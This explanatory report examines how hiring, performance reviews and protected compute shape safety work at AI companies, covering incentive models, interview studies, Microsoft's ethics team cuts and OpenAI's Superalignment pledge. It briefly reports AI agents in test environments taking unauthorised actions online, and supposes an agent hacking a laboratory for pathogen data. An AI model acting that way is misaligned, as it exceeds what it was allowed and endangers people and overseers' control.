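# Safety incentives inside AI organisations: hiring, performance reviews and protected resources

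## Why safety work goes unrewarded, and three ways to change that

A company that develops artificial intelligence broadly has product teams and safety teams. Product teams build models and sell access to them. Safety teams mainly do safety work, which is work meant to find, prevent or limit harm from a product. They test the models, add safeguards, analyse incidents and study how a system might do damage. The chain of managers above a team is its reporting line. The managers above both kinds of team decide pay, promotion, headcount and access to compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and study models. A company's safety incentives depend on whom those managers hire, what they count in performance reviews and bonuses, and how much time, staff and compute they set aside for safety.

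The balance between safety teams and capabilities teams can shift. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that more than 100 technical employees were moving to projects focused on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that they came from the teams that push the frontier of what models can do.

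Financial incentives mostly work against rewarding safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Companies will have to earn that money back. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on liability insurance for AI developers, judges it likely that managers' own incentives favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. A company can pay its staff for other things even when they care about safety.

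### Why prevention earns little credit

Successful safety work prevents problems, and it is hard to promote someone for a problem that never happened. Along with the staff moves, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and broadest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns. The lost time is easy to see. Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It adds that no incident prompted the delay. If the extra weeks prevent a theft of the model or a dangerous flaw in its behaviour, nobody will see what was prevented, and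 a sceptic can say that the delay achieved nothing.

Three months earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped some of their training after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A manager who stops work before such an event can't point to it and has only an argument to justify the decision.

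The harm from skipped safety work also tends to come late. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who study management at MIT, carried out more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. A supervisor who puts off maintenance, write Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, first enjoys a "grace period" of higher output and lower costs, and only later sees the machines wear out. A software engineer who skips the documentation to finish on time pays for it weeks or months afterwards, when she comes back to fix the bugs. (Postponed prevention can feed on itself, since the failures it causes leave even less time for prevention.)

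The title of their article comes from an engineer at a car company. The firms they studied promoted people who rescued troubled projects at the last minute, and those people, once in senior positions, tended to favour others like themselves. One project leader described his own career this way. The evidence comes from interviews and close observation, which don't show how often this happens, and none of the firms built AI. But the mechanism requires only that rescues are visible and prevention is not, which is also the case at an AI company.

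Prevention may go unrewarded because people don't value it or because they don't see it. Political scientists have debated a version of this question about disaster spending. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in damage. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found in national surveys that a large majority preferred prevention to relief and wanted more spending on it, even if that meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. They suggest that voters may never hear about prevention, whereas relief follows an event that makes the news.

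Votes are better evidence of what people value than survey answers, and Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. The right remedy for a company depends on whether its managers value safety. If they undervalue it, the company needs different managers or stronger rules. If they value it but cannot see who is doing it well, better information might be enough.

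### Rewarding one thing, measuring another

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave the general pattern its best-known name in a 1975 essay, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. In one of Kerr's examples, universities hope professors will teach well but reward them almost entirely for research. Kerr put much of the blame on a fascination with objective criteria and an overemphasis on easily visible behaviour. An AI company does the same if it hopes for careful testing but promotes people for launches.

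The obvious cure is to reward the behaviour a company wants. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a later chapter whose title plays on Kerr's, argues that the accounting literature took this too far, treating measurement and bonuses as enough to produce that behaviour and neglecting the company's other ways of encouraging it.

Rewarding safety requires a way to tell who is good at it. A safety metric is a number or rating that a company uses to judge how well a person, a team or the whole firm does on safety. Safety-linked pay is a bonus or salary that depends in part on such a metric. Lagging indicators count harm that has happened, such as injuries or leaks of private data. Leading indicators count preventive work or warning signs, such as the share of planned inspections that staff carried out on time, or the share of model launches that went ahead only after the safety tests were complete.

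*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for the chemical industry from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes the case for leading indicators. It argues that too many organisations learn about weak controls only from failures, and that chance often decides whether a failure ends in a minor spill or a catastrophe. A clean record may therefore reflect good controls or good luck. For every critical control, the guide recommends a leading indicator, which routinely checks that the key actions take place as intended, and a lagging indicator, which records the times when the control failed to deliver. HSE draws the line slightly differently from the definition above, counting a near miss as lagging even if nobody was hurt, because a control has already failed by then.

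Hopkins (2009), writing about industrial disasters, points out that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is separate from the one between personal safety (preventing a worker's fall, for example) and process safety (preventing a plant explosion). The two distinctions are often confused. Each kind of safety can have both leading and lagging indicators, and a low injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) cautions that leading metrics do not predict the future, although people often take "leading" to mean "predictive". These metrics give a company the chance to act early, but a team can finish every test on the list and still miss a dangerous behaviour that nobody wrote a test for.

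### The multitask problem

If safety is hard to measure and releases are easy to measure, rewarding only what can be measured can be worse than paying no bonus at all. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Pay affects which tasks people attend to as well as how hard they work. The multitask problem is that when one of two tasks is easier to measure and reward, people shift effort to it from the other.

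Their running example is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which tests cannot. Leave aside noise in the measurement for a moment. The best reward per unit of the measured task is then

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of the measured task, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work displaced by each extra unit of measured work. For example, if a unit of release work were worth $100 to a company, a unit of safety work were worth $120, and each extra unit of release work displaced half a unit of safety work, the company should pay $40 for a unit of release work, because it would lose $60 worth of safety work. If workers dislike risk, noise in the measure of release work lowers the reward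 further.

This leads to the rule the article is known for, which is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any task that competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in the extreme case there should be no reward at all. In their example, a client can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and speed and detail compete for the same hours, the best contract is a fixed wage, because any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to focus only on speed.

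The result depends on people doing some work without a bonus, which seems a reasonable assumption for researchers who chose their field. It also depends on the tasks competing. When doing one makes the other easier, stronger rewards for the measured task help both. Automated tests that catch dangerous behaviour and also speed up a launch would be an example.

### A worked example

A simplified version, without the noise and with a term for conscience, makes the remedies easier to see. A worker splits effort between release work, e₁, and safety work, e₂. Each unit of release work earns a reward b₁, and each unit of safety work earns b₂. The worker also cares about safety for its own sake, by an amount v per unit. Effort becomes more tiring the more of it there is. The worker chooses e₁ and e₂, neither of them below zero, to maximise

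b₁·e₁ + (b₂ + v)·e₂ − (e₁ + e₂)²/2

The last term is the cost of effort. The marginal cost of another unit of work equals the worker's total effort so far, whichever task it goes to. So the worker puts all their effort into the task with the higher return, and stops when total effort equals that return.

Let b₁ = 10, b₂ = 0 and v = 4. Each unit of effort returns 10 on release work and 4 on safety work, so the worker spends all ten units on release work. The worker cares about safety, but this doesn't show in their behaviour. Someone with v = 9 would behave the same way.

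Four changes would produce some safety work:

| Change | Release work | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| None (b₁ = 10, b₂ = 0, v = 4) | 10 | 0 |
| Hire someone with v above 10, say 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Raise b₂ above 6, say to 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Cut b₁ below 4, say to 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Reserve three units for safety | 7 | 3 |

The first change is to hire for what people in the field call a safety mindset, meaning the habit of asking how a system could fail or be misused and the willingness to make some personal sacrifice to act on the answer. The next two work through performance reviews and pay. The last works through protected resources, which are time, staff, money or compute that a company reserves for safety work and product teams cannot take back at will. With three units reserved, the worker still stops at a total of ten, which leaves seven for release work.

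The all-or-nothing jumps occur only because the model treats the two tasks as perfect substitutes. Real people would shift more gradually. In the model, if b₂ is exactly 6, both tasks return 10, and the worker is content with any split of the ten units that a manager asks for. To get both kinds of work from one person through pay alone, a company has to make them pay equally well, which is hard when it can measure only one of them.

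Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and another does the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak ones. In the example, a worker with v = 4 and no release work to do puts four units into safety without any reward. This is a fair economic argument for having a safety team. They concede that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can split up work, and that the same person sometimes has to be responsible for both output and quality. For example, an engineer who decides how much access to give an AI agent is doing release work and safety work in one decision.

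### How each remedy can fail

Hiring for a safety mindset fails if applicants can fake one, and employers can't read v off a résumé. An applicant with v = 4 who talks like someone with v = 12 gets the job and then does ten units of release work. Sincere people may not stay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mills interviewed, left the company in 2024 over safety concerns. If those who care most are the first to leave, a company's average v can fall even while it recruits well.

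Raising b₂ runs into the original problem, which is that the company cannot pay for safety work it cannot measure. It pays for a safety metric instead, which gives employees a reason to game it by improving the number without improving what it was meant to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, passed the answers to a statewide test to her pupils to raise her performance rating. In industries that pay bonuses for low injury rates, the equivalent is not reporting an injury. In the model, gaming is a third activity that earns b₂ for almost no effort, and raising b₂ makes it more attractive along with the real work.

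The main advantage of cutting b₁ is that it needs no safety metric. The disadvantage, shown in the table, is that total effort falls from ten units to four, which a company in a close race will be slow to accept. The company may not even control b₁, because employees who own shares gain from a successful launch whatever their performance review says. The larger the expected valuation, the less a change in the bonus formula matters.

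Reserving time for safety work is effective even when a worker's preferences have not changed, but that worker will still want the time back, because each unit moved from safety to release work gains them 10 and loses them 4. A manager with a launch date feels the same pull, probably more strongly. Three reserved units are not protected if a manager can reclaim them in a busy month. Someone who is not responsible for the launch must therefore control the reservation, or a rule must protect it without needing anyone's permission, as Google has tried with its reliability engineers. Even then, workers can spend the reserved hours badly.

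### What the model leaves out

The worker in the example acts alone, but safety mostly comes from groups, and it is hard to say whose test or objection made the difference. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a closely related problem, in which bonuses for individual projects draw people away from a team effort where nobody can identify individual contributions. The model also leaves out status. Engineers care about who gets the interesting problems and whose opinion counts in a meeting, and a company can raise every safety bonus while showing that its best people work on something else.

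The most serious omission for AI is probably uncertainty about which safety work helps. The variable e₂ stands for effort that makes the product safer, which assumes people know what kind of effort does that. Chemical plant operators have had decades to learn which valves to inspect, but an AI safety researcher may spend a year on a method that turns out to be useless. When a test finds nothing, the model may be safe or the test may be poor. Strong rewards for particular kinds of safety work could therefore push a company towards whatever is easiest to specify. This is a reason to prefer hiring and protected time to bonuses, since both leave the choice of work to people who know the subject. However, leaving the choice to them also makes it harder to notice when they have chosen badly.

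Finally, effort in the model turns into safety by itself, whereas in a company someone has to act on what the safety team finds. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from disasters in other industries, argues that whether safety practices change anything depends on the authority, incentives and decision-making structures around them. It also warns against treating culture as a component to install. Risk culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether people notice, raise and act on risks. A good one allows a junior operator to overrule a senior one when safety demands it, but someone still has to do so. AI companies' published safety plans give these habits little attention. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 8 of 12 developers at 10% or lower on risk culture. A safety team is under-resourced if it lacks the staff, time, compute,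 information or authority that its assigned task needs, and a team that lacks only authority can do excellent work without changing any product.

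## Responsible-AI staff in technology companies: what interview studies found

Most technology companies took up "responsible AI" around 2018. The term covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, and much of the work is safety work in the broad sense. Researchers have since interviewed many of the people who do it about what happens to their findings and their careers.

### Measured on revenue

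*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on 26 interviews from late 2019 with staff at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. The interviewees worked in product management, engineering, law, policy and several other functions. Fourteen worked alone on responsible AI rather than in a team. Eleven did this work voluntarily, on top of their official jobs.

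The interviewers asked what each company's pay and review system was meant to encourage and what it actually encouraged, a distinction Kerr also drew. Interviewees most often said that their employers measured them on work that generated revenue. Those in product teams had to express their results as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave), which may not reflect the removal of a bias before launch. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting responsible-AI work into their performance evaluations. Several companies formed a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model being prepared for release.

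When asked about an ideal future, the interviewees wanted product teams' performance targets to include responsible AI, and evaluations to give credit for qualitative work. Most also wanted a compulsory review before the release of any new feature. At a workshop the researchers later held at a machine-learning conference, several groups went further and proposed a power to veto AI systems without being overruled.

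### Persuasion in place of authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were mostly friendly to them, but even full-time ethics staff usually had no formal review early in a project, no dedicated resources and no power to require a change before launch. Because they had to rely on persuasion, Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs", adapting a sociological term for people who try to establish new practices in an institution. One, whom they call Dave, would find out who had influence on a product team and get that person into the room. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product.

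Product metrics made the work of responsible-AI staff harder. Teams tried to raise a "North Star" metric, the figure that mattered most to their company, and some feared that any fairness fix would lower it. James, a doctoral student who interned at a company that depended on user engagement, had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company changed nothing. When ethics staff offered engineers tools for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked whether they had to reach a score of 80% or 85%, and often there was no good answer.

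Frequent reorganisations made this worse. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Any team loses some time in a reorganisation, but a team whose influence rests on personal relationships loses more, because a new manager doesn't inherit those relationships. A team with a formal right to review launches would keep that right under a new boss.

Someone who holds up a launch takes a personal risk, because the delay threatens the figures on which colleagues' promotions depend, and probably their own promotion too. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, called loud demands for more brakes "a risky thing to do". Dave left the company where he had started the ethics work because he expected that he would have to blow the whistle on a flawed launch, with no protection if he did. Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure. They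 mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

A few interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and products identified as sensitive in the assessment needed a committee's approval. These interviewees usually liked the arrangement.

### A bonus for predicting a failure

Hazard analysis means working out in advance how a system could fail and what harm would follow. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, discussed it with eight people who build complex systems, advise on them or teach the subject. The participants said that formal methods are common mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. They said other organisations often skip the analysis because it takes time, and some have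 avoided looking for hazards because knowing about a danger could make them culpable. One company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it, so its team tracked hazards in spreadsheets.

One participant had worked at a company that did reward this work. Employees could submit a paper describing a potential failure, and if the failure later occurred, the company paid the author a bonus. This is a rare example of a company paying for foresight, and it has the advantage that managers don't have to judge the quality of a warning, because the bonus depends on whether the failure occurs.

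However, the scheme pays for warnings that nobody acted on. An engineer who warns that a chatbot could leak customers' addresses gets a bonus if the company ignores the warning and the addresses leak, but nothing if the company fixes the flaw. Unless false alarms are penalised, engineers also have an incentive to file a warning about everything. Martelaro and colleagues also describe the bonus more loosely, as covering hazards "later identified". If that includes hazards that testers confirm before release, most of the first problem disappears. The account comes from one person and includes no figures on whether reports rose or failures fell.

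### What newer studies add

Responsible-AI work has become somewhat more formal since 2019. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Early studies described improvised work by individual advocates. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated jobs and established testing procedures, and for some staff good documentation now counts towards their performance targets. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of staff who do not champion responsible AI (RAI), likewise notes that it is now a formal task for many people.

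Responsible-AI staff are no longer typically volunteers, as they were in 2019, but they still complain that their work is a low priority. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often put responsible AI behind other AI development. Staff describe severely understaffed teams, insecure jobs and evaluations rushed to fit product teams' schedules. Some say that colleagues avoid the field because other work comes with more resources. Start-ups have even more trouble than large firms finding time for responsible AI.

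Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs, all of whom used generative AI at work or built it into products. The ethics entrepreneurs had seen product managers as the people with power, but these product managers saw themselves as upholding standards that their leaders set. Some assumed that another team had already checked for harm. One product manager complained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

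In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, while 77% named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like. Because 27% also chose "none", a few people must have given contradictory answers. If the 77% figure is roughly right, a bonus alone would do little, since many of these managers would not know how to earn it.

Respondents most often adopted the easiest practices. About 47% had taken steps to protect data privacy, but only 14% had done adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Respondents who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI had roughly two to four times the odds of having adopted any given practice. Clear incentives were associated with more auditing and testing, but not reliably with privacy or transparency measures, which people can take without much help. Smith and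 colleagues adjusted for firm size and industry, but companies with committed leaders may differ in other ways, for example by hiring people who would have run the tests anyway.

### Whom the studies missed

These findings come from small groups of people who chose to talk. Rakova and colleagues found participants through referrals. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 to get eight. People with a grievance may be more willing to take part, but non-disclosure agreements kept others away, possibly including some with worse experiences. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The 161 studies in the review share these weaknesses, since 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most also predate generative AI or leave it out, and Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI,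 Anthropic and other frontier developers.

The studies include few of the senior managers who set priorities, and those managers might answer that the responsible-AI staff's requests were not worth the delay. Ali and colleagues interviewed one director outside responsible AI, Siva, who had never felt the need to consult the fairness team and said that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. Academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

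Rakova, Ali, Martelaro, Smith and their colleagues did not measure harm to users. Their interviews are good evidence of how companies treat responsible-AI work, but they cannot show that rewarding a team better would have made any particular product safer.

### How a team ends up under-resourced

Together, the studies suggest a common sequence of events. None of them followed a single team through the whole sequence, so this account combines findings from different companies.

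1. The company makes a public commitment, often under pressure from the press or regulators. Publishing principles is cheap and doesn't oblige any particular manager to do anything.
2. It sets up a small central team to apply the principles, without authority over launches. One former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the team against somebody's product launch.
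3. The team relies on persuasion. This works best on product teams that already care, and much of it has to start again after a reorganisation.
4. Reviews give little credit for the work, so ambitious people have a reason to go elsewhere.
5. When competition speeds up or money gets tight, the company cuts the team, which has no revenue or launch of its own to point to. Meta has broken up Facebook's responsible-AI team, for instance, and OpenAI has dissolved several safety teams.

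### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's published AI principles and the rules written by its Office of Responsible AI. Its tools included a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product could do. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, reports that the team had roughly 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft told those who remained that it was eliminating the team.

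Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting that followed the first cut. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, explained the cut by telling the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He added that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of the effort was moving into product teams. Platformer's account does not mention performance reviews, so it provides no evidence that poor reviews preceded the cuts.

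Microsoft replied that other groups carried on the work and that its overall investment was growing. It said it had closed the team based on its experience of "the most effective organizational structures", according to Neowin's *Microsoft goes into more detail on how it plans to regulate*. In May 2023, Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) reported that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. The total rose to 400 during 2023, with more than half full-time, though some of the additions were existing employees, according to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024).

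There is some merit in spreading responsible-AI work across product teams. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees wanted this, and a central team of 30 could hardly have reviewed everything Microsoft makes. But a specialist inside a product team may well report to the manager responsible for meeting the launch date. Neither headcounts nor activity totals show who can delay a launch, including the figure in Microsoft's 2026 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* of nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers trained.

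An episode from 2022 shows that the team could recommend product changes but not require them. Before the release of Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from text, the team warned in a memo that the tool could imitate artists' work almost perfectly. Microsoft's researchers proposed blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace to sell the work of artists whose names users searched for. Employees told Platformer that the company did neither and launched the tool in test countries anyway. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

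## OpenAI: the promised fifth of its compute and the safety reorganisations since

Microsoft's managers could shrink its Ethics and Society team at any time. In July 2023, four months after Microsoft closed that team, OpenAI made a firmer commitment to part of its own safety work by promising it a fixed share of the company's compute. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the promise and a new team, Superalignment, to be led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

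The team studied how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that it had no way of doing this and gave itself four years to find one. It planned to build a model that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then to run that automated researcher on the vast amounts of compute the plan required.

Compute also helped with recruiting. OpenAI wanted machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment, and such people tend to go where they can run large experiments. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

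OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet", but said it expected many teams to contribute.

### What happened to the compute

The team lasted ten months. Shortly after it ended, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. He cited six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work.

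By their account, the team got its compute from OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers who need more between reviews can request "flex" compute, which is extra access to the specialised chips that train and run models. Senior managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the rejections, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One of the six said there was never a clear method for calculating the 20%.

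The Superalignment team's compute was never a protected resource. Nobody had written down how much the team should get in a given quarter, so managers broke no rule when they refused its requests for compute. Those managers were also responsible for the company's other research, which needed the same chips. The team apparently had nobody outside that group to appeal to.

Kahn's sources described Sutskever as the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. In November 2023, Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said that the team's compute shortages got worse after this. Another said that the team had had them from the start.

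The pledge looks weak on either account. If the five are right, the team's budget depended on one man's standing with his colleagues, much like the influence of the "ethics entrepreneurs" Ali and colleagues interviewed. If the dissenting source is right, even a co-founder's backing was not enough to get the compute.

A new team of about 25 people could hardly have used a fifth of OpenAI's compute in its first months, and a sensible budget might have started small. But the team kept asking for more chips, so it presumably had a use for them. It published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

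### What 20% could mean

According to the same source, the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The first reading would give the team four times as much compute as the second. One unit here is 1% of the work that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do in a year.

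| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Depending on how the pledge is read, the total varies by a factor of four and the first-year amount by a factor of ten. In its ten months, the team would have received about 17 units if the pledge meant a fifth every year, about 4 if it meant 5% a year, and fewer than 2 if most of the compute was to come at the end.

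Compute that arrives late is also less useful to a research team than the same amount delivered early. Early experiments determine which later ones are worth running, and a team with 2 units a year may not learn how to use 14. The team may also no longer exist by then. If a company plans to deliver most of a four-year compute commitment in the last year, but dissolves the team in the first, the team will have received very little.

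The words "secured to date" made the pledge smaller still, because they fixed the base in July 2023 while OpenAI kept buying compute. If its total doubled every year, from 100 units to 200, 400 and 800, then in the fourth year 20 units would be 2.5% of the total and 5 units would be about 0.6%. Anyone who remembered the promise as "20% of OpenAI's compute" expected far more than the company had offered, even on the most generous reading.

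In April 2026, a New Yorker article about Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of the compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary. Farrow and Marantz also drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left to found their own AI companies, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). As rivals of OpenAI, Sutskever and Amodei are not neutral sources, but the figure is consistent with what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier.

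It also fits the last row of the table. A back-loaded pledge would give a team 1% or 2% in its first year, which is much less than a fifth, or even a twentieth. So even if the New Yorker's figure is exactly right, it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But if nobody can show that the promise was broken until the fourth year, the team has very little to point to when a manager refuses a request in the first year.

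### OpenAI's reading of the pledge

US senators asked OpenAI in 2024 whether it would honour the commitment. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said it had always meant the compute to go to safety efforts across the company, "not just to a specific team", and that it was still upholding the commitment.

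The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. However, the announcement was about superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. "AI safety" is much broader. If it includes filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, OpenAI could spend the whole 20% on work it would have done anyway. The four years end in July 2027, and even then outsiders will not be able to tell whether OpenAI kept the promise unless it publishes a breakdown.

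The text of the pledge and OpenAI's reply to the senators are public. Leike said under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The refused requests, the executives' part in them and the figure of 1% to 2% come from the press, and Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to his questions. Still, it is hard to doubt that the team was short of compute, because several accounts agree on it and OpenAI, in its reply, disputed whom the compute was for but did not claim that the Superalignment team received a fifth.

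### Reorganisations from 2024 to 2026

Leike resigned on 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever did. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

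Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions for all its projects. Altman was to lead it (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). A committee cannot do much to restrain a chief executive who leads it. OpenAI seems to have seen the problem, because in September Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

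Meanwhile, staff kept leaving. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, said resignations had drastically reduced the number of researchers working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as people.

In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left at the same time. According to Fortune (2024), he complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish and wrote that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. His departure was less of a protest than Leike's. He criticised AI companies in general for neglecting safety, and he listed Altman among the people who had commented on drafts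 of his post.

The next large change came in July 2026, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. This account comes from *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which follows a report in Wired.

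A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain those risks. The report described the change as streamlining before OpenAI sells shares to the public. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

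Both accounts describe senior staff in charge of separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to Jain. The accounts disagree about whether several specialists under one manager still make up a team. This matters because some risks cross subjects. An AI agent that breaks into a laboratory's computers to get a pathogen's genetic sequence is both a cybersecurity risk and a biological one, and somebody has to look at both. Under OpenAI's description, that person is Jain, who also runs the rest of safety.

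The interview studies found that safety staff lose influence when their organisation restructures often, whatever the new structure. An ambitious researcher choosing a team at OpenAI in 2026 could also see that Superalignment had lasted ten months and that AGI Readiness no longer existed either. Even a researcher who cares about safety might reasonably prefer a team they expect to still exist at the next promotion round.

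### Should safety sit inside research?

When Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained why they were bringing safety and capabilities work together. They wrote that they needed "a very tight feedback loop" with rigorous testing, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical but saw a case for making the Superalignment researchers less isolated.

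There are good reasons for safety researchers to work alongside the people who design a model's training. Many safety properties depend on choices that researchers make during training. For example, developers can watch for bad intentions by reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, but only if its training leaves that reasoning readable. A safety researcher on the same team can object to a design early, while one in a separate department may not hear about it until the model is finished and changing it would take months.

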